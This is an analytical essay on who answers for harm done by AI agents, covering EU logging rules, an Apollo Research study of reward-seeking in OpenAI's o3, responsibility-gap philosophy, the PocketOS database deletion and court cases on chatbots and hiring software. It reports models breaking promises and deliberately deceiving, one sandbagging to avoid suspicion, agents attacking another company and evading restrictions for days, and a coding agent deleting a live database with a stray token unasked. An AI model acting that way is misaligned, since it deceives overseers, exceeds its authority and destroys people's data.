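The European Union has a logging rule, but it doesn't apply yet. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 26(6) will make deployers of those systems keep the logs for at least six months, as the software vendor Grepture explains. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists record-keeping among the obligations that the European Commission proposed to reschedule, and the EU adopted the change on 8 July. Captain Compliance, a privacy-compliance company,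 gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the first date applies to stand-alone high-risk systems and the second to those built into products.

Six months of logs would have covered the roughly eight weeks it took to discover the Medicare breach and the four months it took to link the RubyGems attack to OpenAI, but a lawsuit could easily last longer. The rule also probably wouldn't have covered either case. "High-risk" is a legal category for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and an agent that looks up spending on medicines doesn't obviously belong in it. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a regulator could at least argue that the exemption doesn't apply to an agent with access to the live internet.

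American courts expect a company that sees a lawsuit coming to preserve the relevant evidence it has. That duty covers existing logs, but it doesn't require a company to have recorded its agent's instructions.

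## Whether agents have aims of their own, and why it matters for blame

Ferguson's phrase "wills and desires of their own" combines three separate questions: whether an agent is conscious or wants anything, whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it, and whether either would make its maker less responsible. He wrongly treats the absence of desires as an answer to the other two.

Ferguson illustrated his view in Austin with a meme, which Bolt quotes. A man tells his computer to hack a website and is horrified when it reports that it has. Ferguson said this seemed to "play itself out over and over". But the meme doesn't fit the OpenAI case, because the man's computer hacks the site he told it to hack. OpenAI had told its agents to attack one test program through one flaw, and they attacked another company.

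### Feeling and wanting

In September the Associated Press warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand" and advised them to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and who it could affect. Anika Collier Navaroli discusses the warning in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) and argues that humanlike language removes accountability for flaws that people designed into these systems. She compares AI agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering from an earlier holiday how the passwords worked. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment. The example is an odd one for her purpose, since the child plainly has a will, and she credits the child with "a ton of motivation".

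The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the Hugging Face attack as the rise and fall of "agent civilizations". He wrote that the agents "felt" frustration, and he likened a coordinator to Philip II of Macedon. He also quoted one agent's reasoning, which included an "emotional check" and the word "sacrifice". In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) replies that there is no evidence that the agent experienced emotion or grasped mortality. She is right about the evidence. A model trained on human writing can produce the vocabulary of sacrifice whether or not it feels anything, so a transcript can't show whether it does.

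*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, links blame to the capacity to feel. Holding someone morally responsible means treating them as a fit target for anger, praise or punishment, and there is no point in directing these at something they cannot affect. According to the chapter, today's machines cannot be affected in this way, so blaming one would be absurd, but it leaves open whether later machines could be. In its thought experiment, a scientist replaces a person's cells one by one with microchips that do the same job, which raises the question of whether it would still be nonsense to think that a robot could feel pain. Feeling pain would not be enough to make a robot morally responsible, because dogs feel pain and people don't hold them morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

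So consciousness bears on whether anyone could sensibly blame the agent. Nobody in Austin was proposing to do that.

"Want" also has a thinner meaning that involves no feeling. A chess program "wants" to protect its king in the sense that its moves keep serving that end as the position changes. This way of talking is hard to avoid, even for people who dislike it. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, mocks accounts in which systems "decide" things, and a few lines later writes that a coding agent "decided on its own" to fix a problem. The Associated Press lists "feel" and "want" together, but researchers can test for wanting in the thin sense by changing an agent's circumstances and seeing which end its behaviour keeps serving.

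### Goals that nobody assigned

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a test of this kind with OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at four points during its reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and the process strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The developer hopes the model will learn to do the tasks as intended, but the model may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which the researchers call reward-seeking.

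These two outcomes look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, so the researchers set them against each other. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and meeting transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred a certain style of code and an OpenAI leadership that preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. Both copies then did the same tasks. If R is the share of answers in that style, the basic measure is:

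R (grader prefers it, leadership opposes it) − R (leadership prefers it, grader opposes it)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the shares to log-odds, a scale that keeps differences visible when a share is close to 0 or 100 per cent.

The first tests covered trivial matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' average tendency to favour the grader grew between early and late training, whether the rival was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those rivals against each other and left out the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over the same period. The later versions had therefore not just become more deferential to any authority they had read about.

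The researchers then tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and completing a coding task. In both sets of documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
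|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents. It mostly stopped once its training material described a grader that rewards honesty, even though the same material described leaders who wanted the task done. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model called its plan "explicit deception" in its reasoning and went ahead with it. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

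The percentages come from one training run without safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short and simple, unlike a five-day cyberattack. The researchers also had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so finding no effect on another model would be hard to interpret.

The evidence for the upward trend is stronger. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified the right party. They also tried it on two models whose training by Redwood Research had taught them to cheat on coding tests. In one comparison, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of one of OpenAI's open models and 33 for the original. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

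The paper cites related behaviour in other models. In a case from Anthropic, a model got unauthorised access to the answers and then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested on one of its standard set-ups. Wijk and colleagues later used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the Hugging Face transcripts.

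Ferguson is wrong if he means that agents pursue only the aims people give them, because nobody told o3 to rank its grader above OpenAI's leadership. The aim was the model's own in the limited sense that no instruction contained it. But OpenAI chose the training tasks and the grader, and the aim seems to have emerged as a side effect of training. This fits the Hugging Face attack, where most of the agents whose reasoning investigators examined were seeking information about how OpenAI would score them. Unlike a hammer, an agent can change its behavior in response to such information.

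METR had investigated more broadly for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May. It examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and had access to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without people knowing. METR found that agents at several companies had behaved in unintended ways, but it saw little sign of goals that lasted from one session to the next.

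An agent that cheats on today's task and begins tomorrow's with no memory of it isn't carrying out a long-term plan. That is closer to Ferguson's picture than to the headlines about software breaking free. It is only partly reassuring, though, because a joint effort can last even if no single agent has a lasting goal. In July, OpenAI's agents used a message board to pass plans to one another for five days.

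### The responsibility gap

If agents sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, their makers might seem to have an excuse. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known case for this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The paper starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the maker hands control to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

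Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement. He imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and a lot of money is lost. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had been adjusting its own settings since it went into service. Nor could the maker have removed all such errors beforehand, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Software agents also act out of their maker's sight, so the maker may not hear of a fault until much later. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over these machines to be fairly blamed for what they do. Society must then either give them up, which he thinks is unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap.

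His account of the machines has held up well. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice the Medicare breach, and it had not programmed its agents line by line to do what they did. But his conclusion is narrower than his title suggests, because he allows in a footnote that a maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. Ferguson's data-breach example is based on a similar idea, that a company can do wrong by failing to tell people something.

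In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts philosophers' replies into three groups. Some doubt that responsibility gaps exist, some accept them but see little reason for concern, and others accept them and are worried. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) is in the first group. It opposes both the pessimists, who would cut back or halt AI development, and the optimists, who want to bridge the gap, because both assume there is one.

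The Cambridge chapter argues more fully against the gap by rejecting the idea that responsibility requires control at the moment of harm. A driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he knew the risk when he chose to drive. The chapter holds people responsible if they helped to cause the harm, made a considered decision, and knew or should have known what might follow, even if they did not know exactly when or how. It concedes that a gap could remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

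Blame therefore depends a good deal on foresight, and this is where the excuse looks weakest for OpenAI. Its staff had seen agents get around their restrictions twice in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI may not have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but the driver didn't need to foresee that particular cyclist to be at fault. The excuse also gets weaker as more incidents become public. AI companies are now investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents, according to an Axios report cited in Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026). A developer whose agent breaks into an outside system next year will struggle to claim that nobody could have expected it.

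Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the usual problem is too many responsible people rather than too few. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't at fault, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. If an AI drives the lorry, the software engineers, the testers and the user can each owe an explanation, provided they contributed to the crash and had such a duty, and none of them owes less because the others owe one too.

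Kiener's argument is persuasive about explanations, but it doesn't really refute Matthias, who was asking whom people may fairly blame. Kiener acknowledges that the driver in his example can escape blame by showing that he took care, and that most philosophers don't count answering without fault as true moral responsibility. In the Australian case, his argument clearly implies that OpenAI owed Services Australia an explanation once it knew about the breach, whether or not it was at fault. OpenAI was a month late in giving one.

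The Cambridge chapter also argues, as a fallback, that a gap might exist and not matter much. If blame is meant to prevent harm, an engineer can repair the system without anyone being punished, and if it is meant to show respect for a victim, a funeral can do that. The prevention argument assumes that the repair works and that the company has a reason to make it. OpenAI's July repair of its package store kept agents off a message board for only a day after testing resumed. Blame might not have produced a better repair, but the case hardly shows that technical work alone is enough.

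### Dogs, drivers and child soldiers

In Austin, Ferguson argued that because agents are tools, the people who use them answer for the harm. He could have reached the same conclusion without claiming that agents are tools. Dogs and delivery drivers have wills of their own, yet a dog's owner still answers for a bite, and a driver's employer may still have to pay for a crash. The Cambridge chapter describes an army officer who gives a child a weapon to fight the enemy, and the child then kills civilians. Few people would hold the child responsible, but nearly everyone would blame the officer, because he took the risk knowing that he could not control what followed.

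The tool premise may even make Ferguson's case harder. A shop that sells a sound hammer usually has no further responsibility for it, and the buyer has few duties beyond using it carefully. People expect much more from someone who keeps a dangerous dog, including a fence, a lead and some attention to how the animal has behaved before. If an agent may do things nobody asked for, the company running it has more reason to contain and watch it than it would have with a hammer. A developer is also more closely connected to its agent than an owner is to a dog, because the developer creates the agent as well as training it. The unassigned aim in the o3 experiment seems to have come from the developer's own training.

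A company that says its agent acted on its own makes the reverse mistake. The statement may be accurate, but whether it excuses anyone depends on what the company knew and what precautions it took. An agent's independence can affect blame somewhat. In the Cambridge chapter's example, a soldier approves a drone strike because a defective drone has identified the wrong man, and most people would think him less responsible than if he had picked out the victim himself. But his share of the blame is smaller because he relied on faulty information from a machine somebody else had made, whereas a developer testing its own agent has no other manufacturer to blame.

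Some areas of law follow these moral judgements further than others. Zweifel-Keegan thinks that consumer protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far.

### Engineering and management

People who work on AI safety can object to the word "tool" without excusing companies, because agents don't always pursue the objectives their developers intended. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes two strands of safety research. One, called alignment, tries to make systems pursue those objectives reliably. The other relies on external control and security. If agents simply did as they were told, alignment would require little more than clear instructions. OpenAI's instructions in the Hugging Face test were clear enough, but its agents spent days getting around them.

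The o3 experiment suggests why better-worded instructions might not help. When a model misbehaves, the standard remedy is to train it against the behaviour, but a reward-seeking model might learn only what the grader checks for. Højmark and colleagues expect this to get worse as companies do more reinforcement learning and models become better at recognising tests. They have little evidence for this forecast so far, but a regulator who saw the model as only a tool could easily miss the problem, because they would look up the instruction, find it sensible, and have nothing further to ask about the model.

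In the Homeland Security Newswire article, a technology-law scholar argues that the word "rogue" gives the misleading impression that companies could have done little to stop their agents. The scholar says that software given a fixed objective and no limits will try every option, and that computer scientists have recognised this problem for decades. The scholar names it after *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a military computer treats nuclear war as a game. The scholar's description may well fit the Medicare breach, but it fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because OpenAI had specified a limit and the agents ignored it. OpenAI's failure there was to rely on the limit and not act on the warnings.

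People can reject the word "rogue" and still worry about AI. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the term an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines, but also reports that increasingly concerned researchers want AI development to slow down. Later in September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also called for a slowdown. Sceptics wondered what had changed, which is a reasonable question when a company uses its own failures as evidence that the technology is dangerous.

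An accident in April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, shows how the two problems combine. As Brinsa tells it, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with a credential. Without being asked to fix the problem, it found an access token for the firm's cloud account in an unrelated file and deleted a storage volume that turned out to hold the live database. The agent would not have deleted the database if it had stopped and asked for help, or if nobody had left it a token with the power to do so.

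## Developer, deployer or user: who answers for an agent

In the laboratory incidents, OpenAI had built the agents, deployed them and set their tasks, so it made little difference which of those roles Ferguson meant. Most businesses that use agents share these roles with other companies. One company trains the model, another builds a product around it, and a third gives that product access to its files, which may contain the keys to a fourth company's servers. PocketOS had this arrangement when a coding agent deleted its live database in April 2026.

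### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Two of the four companies have published their own accounts. The first came from PocketOS's founder, the day after the deletion. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, explains that the agent was a product called Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude, and that the firm kept its data with a cloud host called Railway. By his account, this is what happened on the afternoon of Friday 24 April:

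1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and set about fixing the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway, which nobody had asked it to do.
2. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets one program send commands to another. PocketOS had created the one it found to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send Railway a single delete command.
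4. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The backups went with the live database.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that used PocketOS, and the firms had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could access was three months old, so he spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

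Crane also asked the agent to explain the deletion, and he calls its reply a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken every principle it was given. A model can give a plausible but false explanation of its actions, so the reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted. It is better evidence of what rules the agent had been given, because it quoted one of them and Crane recognised the wording.

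That rule forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, so the rule, the only specific prohibition in Crane's account, didn't literally cover deleting a cloud volume. Any sensible employee would still have seen that the rule's purpose covered the deletion, and in its reply the agent treated the deletion as far worse than the acts the rule listed. Crane says the wording is consistent with both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules, so it isn't clear which company wrote it.

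Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and confirms that Railway's API, which lets other programs send Railway commands, carried out the deletion immediately. A person deleting the same database from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it.

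The two accounts conflict over whether Railway offered tokens with limited powers. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. According to Abdelwahab, narrower ones existed, and PocketOS's token had the widest scope available, covering the whole account, when it could have been limited to a single project or even a single environment. He concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave people more access than they needed.

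Each seems partly right. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes mostly limit where a program can act. Only one option, designed for outside apps that a user logs in to, has fine-grained permissions. Crane wanted a token that could only manage domains, and it isn't clear that an ordinary project token would have given him that. But a token limited to a project or environment that didn't contain the live database would have prevented this loss.

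Despite Crane's fears about the backups, Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported within days. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate disaster copies off site, and that the old command the agent used had only made the backups look unavailable. The company also extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API.

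### Four companies and three roles

| Company | Role | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer of the model | How the model tends to behave when something blocks its task |
| Cursor | Developer of the agent product | The product's standing instructions and its built-in checks on risky commands |
| PocketOS | Deployer and user | The task, the project rules and the files within the agent's reach, including the one with the token |
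| Railway | Cloud host | What the token could do, and whether a deletion took effect at once |

Dividing responsibility only among this agent's developer, deployer and user leaves out Railway, which could have prevented the immediate loss most easily by giving API commands the delay that its dashboard already had.

Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway. He points out that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands and a Plan Mode that limits an agent to reading until someone approves its plan. He doesn't mention whether PocketOS had Plan Mode switched on. He left Anthropic's share of the blame for a later article. All he says about his own firm is that it would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

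Other programmers were less forgiving of PocketOS. *Empty Pockets*, an article on The Daily WTF, a site about programming blunders, criticises Railway for the token's powers but also asks why PocketOS was storing the token among its code. In sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one Railway customer called the token's powers dangerous, and another said people would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did".

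If the person wielding the tool is the one who put it to work, then PocketOS was wielding the agent. That is a reasonable answer for a rental firm that lost its Saturday bookings. The firm had paid PocketOS for a working system and had no dealings with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, so it shouldn't have to work out which of them was at fault. The answer is much less satisfactory for PocketOS, which was also a victim. Ferguson's principle would leave PocketOS with its own loss, although it had bought the agent from one company and the delete function from another. Its contracts with those suppliers would probably decide much of any dispute over the loss, and software contracts often cap what a supplier has to pay.

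Brinsa gives a hypothetical example in which it is even harder to see how responsibility is split. An employee asks an agent to resolve a customer's complaint, wanting only a draft reply. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the product's developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. The agent emails somebody's private details to the wrong person. Each company's choice might have been harmless on its own, and the employee's request explains very little of what went wrong.

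Brinsa also argues that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access "it had been handed". That is technically right, since Railway accepted the token. But PocketOS had issued the token for managing domains and did not know it could do anything else. Giving the agent that power by accident may have been careless, but it hardly amounts to authorising the deletion.

Some lawyers would rather limit what the software can do than rely on it to obey. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that interfaces such as APIs already restrain software agents, arguably more strongly than the law restrains a human agent. An interface can block a command, whereas a court can only punish a person afterwards. The PocketOS case supports putting the control in the interface, but it also shows that the control can be missing. Railway's interface required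 only a valid token. Crane, who suffered the loss, reached a similar conclusion, writing that an agent's written instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

### Whose act it is in law

In American law, "agent" already means a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The main summary of agency law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. Judges often follow it, though they don't have to.

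Only a person can be an agent in this sense, as Powell explains in a law article on whether software could ever qualify, so an AI agent is not one. The Restatement classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Its commentary adds that if a program malfunctions unexpectedly, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument.

So the law in this area already treats agents as tools, as Ferguson does. An employer can sometimes avoid paying for harm done by an employee who was on personal business instead of doing the job, such as a delivery driver who takes the van to visit a friend. A tool has no business of its own, so a company cannot make that argument about its software. PocketOS could not tell a rental firm that the agent was acting outside its job when it deleted the database.

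Desai and Riedl share some of Ferguson's dislike of humanlike language. They call AI agents "fundamentally software" and warn that treating them as legal agents helps people who want to argue that software is, or soon will be, conscious. But they still use agency law as a list of problems that engineers need to solve, such as how far an agent's authority extends and what an outsider dealing with it can know. They also find that current methods of training AI lack anything like a human agent's duty of loyalty to the principal, and they want developers to add one.

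The Restatement's rule attributes a program's act to whoever uses the program, but a claimant will usually still have to show that the act was wrongful. A car is its driver's instrument too, and drivers aren't liable for every crash. The rule is little help against the company that made the program. It is also easiest to apply when there is only one user, whereas PocketOS used Cursor, and Cursor's product used Claude.

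#### The airline's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company that blamed its software is a Canadian small-claims case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that he could book at once and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page of the site, the airline didn't accept applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

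The airline argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal person, a description that commentators often attribute to Air Canada itself. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held the airline "responsible for all the information on its website", whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

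Air Canada lost partly because it brought so little evidence. The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which means giving out misleading information without taking reasonable care. A company could therefore still defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, or that the customer had no good reason to rely on the information. It could also cite its contract with the customer, but Air Canada's attempt to do so failed because it never produced the relevant terms.

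The tribunal also heard nothing about who had designed or programmed the chatbot, as the Canadian law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) noted. Moffatt sued and won against the deployer, so the ruling doesn't show what a developer might owe. It doesn't bind courts in the United States either, and the chatbot only answered a question rather than taking action on somebody else's computer.

#### The hiring software

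A federal case in San Francisco tests the developer's liability. Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023 after 80 to 100 rejections from employers that used its software. Federal laws against job discrimination cover employers and their agents, in the legal sense, so the question was whether a software vendor could be an agent.

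In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent of the employers using its software because "its tools are alleged to perform a traditional hiring function", rejecting some candidates and recommending others, according to Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday*. A spreadsheet or an email program would not make its vendor an agent, because employers don't delegate responsibility to it. Lin wrote that drawing a line between software and human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

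Lin illustrated the gap that worried her with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers who use the software don't know this, so they have not intended to discriminate, and the vendor might also escape liability unless the law treats it as their agent.

Workday in effect makes Ferguson's hammer argument, that whoever uses a tool should answer for it, and says it only made the tool. In filings on 10 November 2026 it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. It said that customers switch on and configure the features themselves. A company spokesperson had already told the technology site ITPro that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" (*‘The claims in the suit are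 false’*).

A company can use the word "tool" to avoid blame, just as it can use the word "rogue". Lin looked instead at the job the customer had handed over. If software does work that a person would otherwise do, and does it largely unsupervised, its vendor starts to look less like the maker of a spreadsheet. AI agents fit that description well. But Lin was interpreting discrimination statutes that mention agents in the legal sense, and most laws that might apply to a break-in or a deleted database don't. She was also deciding only whether the case could go ahead if the allegations were true. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

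The case has moved slowly since then. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective age-discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 people did. In June 2026 she refused to throw out the claims under California law, and in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on part of the age claim (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). The plaintiffs then asked for class status, arguing that separate lawsuits would be too complicated and expensive (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

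Workday opposed that in November and also asked Lin to break up the age group. It argues that the three features at issue came from two companies and that no common proof covers hundreds of employers. It told the court that most of its customers have never used one of the three, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Lin has not yet ruled on a class action, although ITPro's article from the summer gives the impression that a judge had already approved one.

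#### California's ban on one excuse

California has come closest to writing Ferguson's view into law. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The law covers developers, deployers and users without specifying which of them is liable. It applies whether or not the agents were following instructions, as Ferguson claims they were. Even if OpenAI proved that its agents had attacked Hugging Face against orders, that would not in itself be a defence in a California lawsuit.

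The law still expressly allows defendants to present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much of the fault belongs to someone else. In a PocketOS lawsuit, Cursor could therefore blame the stored token and PocketOS could blame Railway. The law would not apply to Railway itself, because Railway had not developed, modified or used the agent.

Foreseeability is likely to be the most difficult issue. A company that can't defend itself by blaming the AI can still argue that nobody could have expected what the AI did, and the evidence for both arguments will often be the same. Judges will have to decide how far a company can use the second argument to get around the ban on the first.

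Connecticut has a narrower law, in force since October 2026, which Mills says stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### Ferguson's limit on toolmakers

Ferguson had written about who answers for a tool before the summer's break-ins. On 25 September 2024, two years before he spoke in Austin, the FTC announced its case against Rytr. The company sold a writing assistant with more than 40 functions, one of which drafted customer reviews from a few keywords. Subscribers could generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month. The FTC alleged that the drafts contained invented details and that publishing them would deceive shoppers.

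The charge relied on a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities", under which a company that gives someone else the means to deceive the public can be liable for the deception. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted the doctrine but thought his colleagues had applied it too broadly. He traced the doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing maker that put false wool labels on its goods. The shops knew the labels were false, but their customers didn't.

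Since then, Ferguson argued, the FTC had used the doctrine in two kinds of case. In one, the product was deceptive in itself or had no purpose except to break the law, like the punch boards that shops once bought for illegal lotteries. In the other, a company supplied misleading sales material that someone further down the chain repeated to consumers, as in a pyramid scheme. Rytr had made no false statements, and its tool could help customers write honest reviews. The complaint did not identify any published review that the tool had produced.

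A supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses could still be liable, he wrote, but only if the supplier "knows, or has reason to know" that the recipient will use the product to violate Section 5. Without that limit, he argued, the FTC could go after the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, because almost every technology could serve some illegal purpose.

He wasn't entirely consistent about the test. Near the end of the same discussion he wrote that the government must show the defendant "knew that he was participating" in someone else's wrongdoing, leaving out "reason to know". The broader version, which includes that phrase, would cover a developer that ignored obvious signs that a customer was a criminal, but the narrower one might not. The FTC used the broader version in its 2026 testimony to the Senate, so that version probably better reflects its current position.

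Ferguson's dissent deals with deception, though Zweifel-Keegan describes it as an argument about unfairness and the need to prove substantial injury. Ferguson left the unfairness charge to another Republican commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, whose separate dissent he joined. They lost, and the Commission later approved the final order by 3 votes to 2, according to the FTC. The order banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews.

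On the same day, Ferguson voted for a case against another AI company, DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it could produce valid legal documents. According to the complaint, its staff had never tested whether the documents were any good, and some of the advertised features did not exist. A glowing quotation credited to the Los Angeles Times came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog the newspaper hosted for young people. The FTC (2024) announced that the vote was 5–0 and that DoNotPay had agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

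*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) called the DoNotPay case a great example of enforcing Section 5 against businesses that deceive people about their AI. Ferguson added that the FTC was only holding AI companies to the same standard of honesty as everyone else. As Brinsa points out, DoNotPay was liable because of its claims, while the capability of Rytr's tool was not enough to make Rytr liable.

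In December 2025, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to set aside the Rytr order. It said that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI policy. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) quotes a passage from the new order that matches Ferguson's dissent word for word.

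His view of toolmakers is therefore the Commission's formal position, unlike his remarks in Austin, but it isn't a court ruling. Rytr agreed to the change, so nobody argued the other side before a judge, and a later Commission could return to the old theory.

### How well Austin fits the record

In both years Ferguson suspected that AI companies gain from dramatic talk about their products. In 2024 he wrote that they did not firmly reject predictions of catastrophe because such predictions make the technology sound powerful and help attract investors. In Austin he objected to companies that describe their software as escaping control. He had also written in the Rytr dissent that the law should punish people who cheat with AI "no differently than if they use quill and parchment", which is close to saying that whoever uses the tool should bear the consequences.

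The dissent also supports the narrower reading of Austin, that a developer answers for an agent when the developer itself gives the instructions. Ferguson wanted to protect suppliers from the "subsequent acts of independent third parties", and there was no third party between OpenAI's staff and its agents. If he had meant that developers are liable for whatever their agents do, he would have been abandoning, without saying so, a position his agency had formally adopted nine months earlier.

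PocketOS is a harder case because neither the Austin remarks nor the Rytr dissent covers it. Ferguson's sentence about a tool that does what someone tells it to do doesn't apply, because the firm's staff had not told the agent to delete anything. The Rytr test, which is about what a supplier knew of the buyer, doesn't help either, because there was no dishonest customer whose plans Cursor or Anthropic might have known about. After PocketOS, it is more useful to ask what the supplier knew about the product, and how often it does things that nobody asked for. Ferguson's dissent does not address that, which is unsurprising because Rytr's software only wrote text for people to copy.

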